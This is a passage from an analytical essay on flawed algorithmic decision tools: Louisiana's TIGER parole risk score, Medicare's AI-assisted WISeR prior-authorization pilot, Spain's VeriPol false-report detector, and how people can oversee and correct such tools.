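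ProPublica investigated the law with the local newsroom Verite News. The state corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University built TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry) with a $1.75 million federal grant, under a programme meant to help states reduce their prison populations. They wanted to identify the prisoners most likely to reoffend and give them the most counselling, therapy and job training. Keith Nordyke, a lawyer who helped create TIGER, objects to the state using the score to keep people in prison, because it was supposed to help them stay out.

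His objection is fair, but TIGER already had a role in parole before 2024. LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021), an article by the university about its own work, presents TIGER as a guide to who should get parole. In 2016, Nordyke had used a low score to help win parole for Andrew Hundley, who had gone to prison for life at 15. The parole board began considering the scores routinely in 2018, as one factor among several. In 2024, the legislature made a qualifying score a requirement for getting a parole hearing. Seven criminal justice experts told the reporters that no other state does this.

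TIGER's inputs include the person's crimes, work history, age at first arrest, marijuana convictions and earlier parole revocations. Nearly all of these are fixed by the time someone enters prison, and none reflects what he does there. Alexander once violated his parole on a 1994 drug conviction by drinking and staying out after curfew, and the violation still counts heavily against him. Megan Stevenson, an economist at the University of Virginia, says that using work history penalises people from places with few jobs, and drug convictions reflect the heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods.

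The public knows much less about how TIGER combines these factors. The university's article describes 15 years of records on more than 100,000 people released from Louisiana prisons. The university claims an accuracy of at least 80 per cent, against 62 per cent for the 13-question form that TIGER replaced. But the article does not explain what "accuracy" measures or give the weights, whereas every weight in the Public Safety Assessment is published. Eighty per cent would be far better than COMPAS and its rivals achieved in Broward County, so the claim needs an independent test.

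About 13,000 people, nearly half of Louisiana's prisoners, have a moderate or high rating, though some could not have sought parole anyway. The state paroled an average of 32 people a month in 2023 and six a month after the law took effect in August 2024.

TIGER probably does not explain the whole drop. The same law requires a unanimous vote of the board and a longer clean disciplinary record, and the governor, Jeff Landry, had appointed five new members to the seven-member board. The board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of risk scores between August and mid-December, or about 16 a month. Even if every one of those prisoners would have won parole, that is fewer than the 26 a month who are missing. (Others may never have applied, knowing their scores.)

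A score based on old facts can't reflect rehabilitation, and that was clear without an audit. The bill's author, state senator Patrick McMath, defended it as a way to deal with a backlog of hopeless petitions, although the number of cases the board heard had fallen by 40 per cent between 2016 and 2023. By April 2025, several legal scholars were arguing that the law might violate the constitutional ban on increasing a punishment after the crime, but their argument would help Alexander only if a court accepted it.

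### Medicare's letters to its contractors

Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, had rarely required doctors to get approval before treating a patient. In January 2026 it began a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), which requires advance approval for 13 kinds of service in six states. Private companies review the requests with the help of AI, and a clinician must review every denial. Rising spending was a reason to check these services. KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* cites a government warning that spending on one of them, skin substitutes for wounds, had risen by nearly 700 per cent in two years.

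The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, asked for the contracts, tests and audits in January and sued for them in March. It published about 1,000 pages in September. Cohen and Guariglia (2026) announced over 800 more on 27 October in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*. The new batch includes letters from the Medicare agency to four of the six companies. The details below come from Hanson's Newsweek report, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*.

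| Company and state | Date of letter | Problem the agency raised |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 6 February | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days instead of the promised three |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | 20 February | Online portal still not working after a month's extension |
| Zyter, Arizona | 27 February | No decision letters to doctors or patients |
| Virtix Health, Washington | 17 March | Blank or incomplete letters, and "denial patterns that raise questions" |

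In some of the letters, CMS only asked for information. In its letter to Innovaccer, it demanded a plan to correct the problem and threatened to withhold payment. According to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026), the agency also required a plan from Virtix because the company had missed the 72-hour limit on decisions. Genzeon accepted full responsibility and said it had dealt with most of the causes. Zyter said its problems were technical and had not affected the clinical reviews.

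The agency wrote these letters at least seven months before the public saw them, so EFF's disclosures cannot have prompted them. It could act within weeks because it was paying the companies and hearing complaints from doctors. But it mostly pursued late decisions and missing paperwork, which are easy to count. Only the letter to Virtix questioned whether the denials were right. EFF had also asked for any tests of the software's accuracy and bias, and after the September release it wrote that little was known about how the AI systems worked.

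The best-known figures on the reviews are for Texas and come from the Washington Post's reporting in March, not from the released records. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* repeats the Post's figures. About 62 per cent of requests were approved on first submission, and the share rose to 84 per cent after physicians at Cohere Health, the company reviewing requests in Texas, looked at them. The physicians therefore approved about 22 of every 38 requests that were not approved at first.

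The percentages don't show whether the software refused those 38 requests or approved the clear cases and referred the 38 to a physician. EFF's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act* (2026) treats them as a sign that the AI denies too much care, which they would be if the software had refused the requests. If it referred them, the review is working as intended. The complaint also compares the percentages with an approval rate above 92 per cent in private Medicare plans, but Medicare chose the WISeR services because it suspected overuse, so some gap is to be expected.

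Approval rates differ widely between the companies. Two denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix denied more than it approved. Innovaccer's *CMS WISeR Model* (2026), a presentation to Ohio doctors, puts the company's approval rate at about 80 per cent. Think Global Health's *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans* reports that two companies referred reporters' questions about denials to the Medicare agency.

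Some patients clearly waited too long. One request went unanswered for 83 days, and doctors in Ohio described patients crying in pain while they waited. Hanson points out that the letters do not show that the problems caused anyone to lose treatment they needed.

### The withdrawal of VeriPol

Spain's National Police eventually dropped VeriPol, a tool that analysed the text of robbery reports to estimate whether the robbery had happened. According to Civio's *Spanish National Police stop using Veripol* (2025), VeriPol's developers trained it on 1,122 reports from 2015, of which 588 were false. It learned which words were more common in false reports ("lawyer", "insurance") and which in true ones ("bus", "number plate"). When the police introduced it in 2018, they said it was more than 90 per cent accurate.

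That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because false reports seem to be much rarer in a police station than in the training data. In 2019, police ran 49,702 reports through VeriPol and concluded, partly by other means, that 2,338 of them, under 5 per cent, were false. If 50 of every 1,000 reports are false and the tool correctly classifies 90 per cent of each kind, it flags 45 false reports and 95 true ones, so about two in three of the people it flags are telling the truth. Police presumably missed some false reports, which would make that share lower.

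A 2017 pilot seems to contradict this, since 83.5 per cent of the reports that VeriPol marked as false ended with the complainant admitting they had lied. But if officers questioned people harder because of the flag, those confessions are not independent evidence that the flag was right.

*Three predictive policing approaches in Spain* (Martínez Garay, Boix Palop and colleagues, 2024) examined VeriPol and two other tools. According to Civio, its main criticisms were that VeriPol analysed the wording of the police officer who wrote up the complaint rather than that of the alleged liar, that the training sample was small, and that the researchers could find no official data on the tool.

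The police stopped using VeriPol on 21 October 2024. There is little evidence that its critics brought this about. The interior ministry said the reason was that the tool's results were not valid in court. The Blavatnik School of Government (2025) says the withdrawal followed changes in EU regulation. The AI Act, which classes polygraphs as high-risk, had been published about three months earlier, but its requirements for such systems would not apply for years.

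The timing of the critical report doesn't settle the question either. Civio dates the report to late September, a few weeks before the withdrawal, but the university's catalogue dates *Three predictive policing approaches in Spain* (2024) to 23 October, two days after the withdrawal. The researchers had finished most of the work in November 2022. Martínez Garay (2025) thanks the ministry's security department for its help in *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, so officials may well have known about the criticisms before publication.

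Outsiders had been raising doubts about the tool for years. AlgorithmWatch's *Spanish police plan to extend use of its lie-detector* questioned in 2020 whether it worked. Civio asked for the tool's technical documents in February 2023. Spain's transparency council, the Consejo de Transparencia y Buen Gobierno (2023), upheld the request that October, but the ministry then sent links to press releases.

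Officers had largely stopped using VeriPol by 2022, when they ran only 3,762 reports through it, over 90 per cent fewer than in 2019. One station had stopped using it because its officers lacked training. The critics may have helped to end a tool that was already failing. They seem to have had more influence on VioGén, a system that police use to identify likely repeat victims of domestic violence. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that the government announced a major overhaul after officials faced questions about whether VioGén worked.

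Withdrawing a tool does not reopen the cases in which it was used. When Civio asked in December 2024 how often VeriPol had classified a report as false, the ministry refused to answer. Without records of those classifications, outsiders cannot find people who reported a real robbery and were not believed.

### Whether judges correct the score

Officials often defend a doubtful score by saying that a person makes the final decision. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers tested how a score affects that person's decisions. At bail hearings there, a judge decides whether to release someone on a signature alone or require cash bail. The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge would receive the Public Safety Assessment's scores and recommendation, then compared decisions made with and without them.

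*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) analysed preliminary data from this trial and found that the assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. It appeared to make decisions more lenient for women, whatever their risk, and stricter for men rated as risky, which would widen an existing gap between the sexes. The assessment did not substantially change the differences between racial groups.

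A later paper on the trial, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), reports that the judge went against the assessment's recommendation in slightly more than 30 per cent of cases, so the judge was clearly not following it automatically. But this figure doesn't measure how often the judge corrected a bad recommendation, because a judge who disagrees may know something the form leaves out or may be wrong.

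In Dane County, disagreement with the assessment's recommendations may often have been sensible. The 2020 analysis suggests that the recommendations may have been needlessly severe unless a county gives great weight to preventing missed hearings and new crimes. It suggests the same may be true of decisions to jail people generally, with or without the assessment.

The trial fits the wider research. *Man and machine* concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. The harm from a biased score and the benefit from a good one may therefore both be smaller in court than the score's error rates suggest. The same may not hold in other settings, since a nurse with a full waiting room has less time than a judge to disagree with a score.

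Louisiana's parole board used to have the same freedom. In 2021 it considered Alonzo Allen, who had the same TIGER rating as Alexander and a similar record. A board member, Alvin Roche' Jr., asked Allen whether the instrument might be wrong, and Allen said it was. The warden praised his efforts to overcome addiction, and the board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later he was working full time as a truck driver and had not violated his parole. One success doesn't prove that the score was wrong, because many people rated a moderate risk never reoffend. But the board was able to consider evidence that the score didn't include. Under the 2024 law, it would not have heard his case.

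### What a remedy requires

A person has to know about a decision before they can challenge it. Zyter's patients in Arizona initially got no decision letters, and some of the letters from Virtix were blank or incomplete, so those patients had little to base an appeal on. EFF's complaint also describes state programmes that used algorithms to cut people's health benefits without warning or explanation. Courts have ordered several states to disclose such systems, audit them and account for the cuts.

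Alexander got a letter, but he told the reporters that prisoners had "no idea" how the scores worked. A notice would help him only if it listed the entries behind his score, so that he could check them for mistakes.

A prisoner who finds a flaw would also need somebody who could act on it. He might argue that the state recorded a parole revocation that never happened, or that the record is accurate but he has changed since. Until 2024, he could make either argument to the parole board at a hearing. Alexander says officials told him that nothing he did could change his score. Medicare patients are better off in this respect, because their doctors can resubmit a request, or treat the patient anyway and appeal if Medicare refuses to pay.

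An appeal corrects only one case, and most people never file one. When a flaw affects thousands of people, some body needs the power to suspend the tool. Spain's interior ministry could simply stop using VeriPol. In Louisiana, the legislature wrote the score into the eligibility rules, so the corrections department can't waive it. The department might be able to improve the formula, since the university says its researchers keep adjusting it, but only the legislature or a court could lift the bar on everyone with a higher rating.

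Several bodies can oversee WISeR, but none has stopped it so far. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in May that Medicare should have submitted the pilot to Congress before starting it. In July, the Senate rejected a bid to end the pilot in a 46 to 50 party-line vote (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). A month earlier, a Republican-led House committee had approved a ban on funding it, but that bill stalled. Congress will have another chance to end the pilot when the temporary spending law that keeps it going expires on 11 December.

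Anyone who suspends a tool also has to decide what happens to people in the meantime. About a month before WISeR began, Innovaccer warned the Medicare agency that its software was not ready and said the company would approve every request until the software was. In principle, Medicare would bear the consequences of the fault instead of patients, but doctors in Ohio still reported waiting weeks for an answer. Louisiana's law has the opposite default, since a prisoner without a low rating stays in prison.

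Liability gives the company or agency a reason to avoid mistakes in the first place. WISeR shows how weak that reason can be. A company gets up to 20 per cent of what Medicare saves, and loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. Take an invented procedure that costs $1,000:

| Company's decision | Most it can earn |
|---|---|
| Approves the request | $0 |
| Denies it, and the patient doesn't appeal | $200 |
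| Denies it, with a poor quality score | $180 to $190 |
| Denies it, and the patient wins on appeal | $0 |

If one denied patient in four appealed and won, the company could still average $150 per denial. It never earns less from a wrongful denial than from an approval, unless Medicare withholds other payments or ends the contract. A clinician must approve each denial, but at Cohere the reviewing physicians work for the company that profits from the denial. Medicare could change this incentive by charging the company for each overturned denial, or by paying it for the cost of reviews, as it does with the regional contractors that normally process Medicare claims.

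Patients can also sue, but lawsuits are slow. Private Medicare insurers already face suits for using algorithms to deny care, and in February 2025 a judge allowed one against UnitedHealth to proceed. Damages might compensate a patient for money spent or pain suffered, but they cannot restore lost time. US transplant centres offered a more direct remedy. After dropping the race multiplier from the kidney equation, they credited Black patients with the waiting time they had lost. The maker of the care-management algorithm agreed to work on a better target, but there is no comparable record of it finding the patients who had missed out.

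### When the alternative is worse

Supporters of risk scores reply that removing a flawed tool may bring back something worse. One of TIGER's creators said that Louisiana's older form rated so many prisoners as medium risk that almost nobody got out, even people who posed little danger. A senior corrections official said that before TIGER, staff had relied on their experience "and the biases that came along with that". The state's prison population fell from more than 35,000 in 2017 to fewer than 27,000 in 2021. The university credits TIGER with part of this decline, although Louisiana was pursuing wider reforms at the time.

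Scrapping the score could hurt prisoners like Hundley, who used a low rating to persuade a board that might otherwise have refused. The experiments by Lin and colleagues also support keeping some formula, because people who got no feedback predicted violent rearrest much less accurately than COMPAS did.

But not all of TIGER's critics want to abolish it. Three former members of the parole board said they had no objection to using the score as one factor among many, as the board did before 2024. That arrangement also had faults, because some members refused to release anyone with a moderate or high score, but it at least let other members disagree with them.

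The alternative to WISeR is mostly no advance check. Patients would get treatment sooner, but Medicare would pay for more procedures that it considers wasteful or fraudulent. Whether that is worse than WISeR depends on how many of its denials are correct, which nobody can tell from the approval rates. Human reviewers without a financial stake might be better than either, but they would cost money and could also be slow.

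An agency could test whether its staff do better with a score by withholding it in randomly chosen cases and comparing the results, as Dane County did. Louisiana would struggle to do this under its present law because prisoners with moderate and high ratings no longer get hearings. The state therefore cannot learn how many of them the board would have released, or how many would have done as well as Allen.
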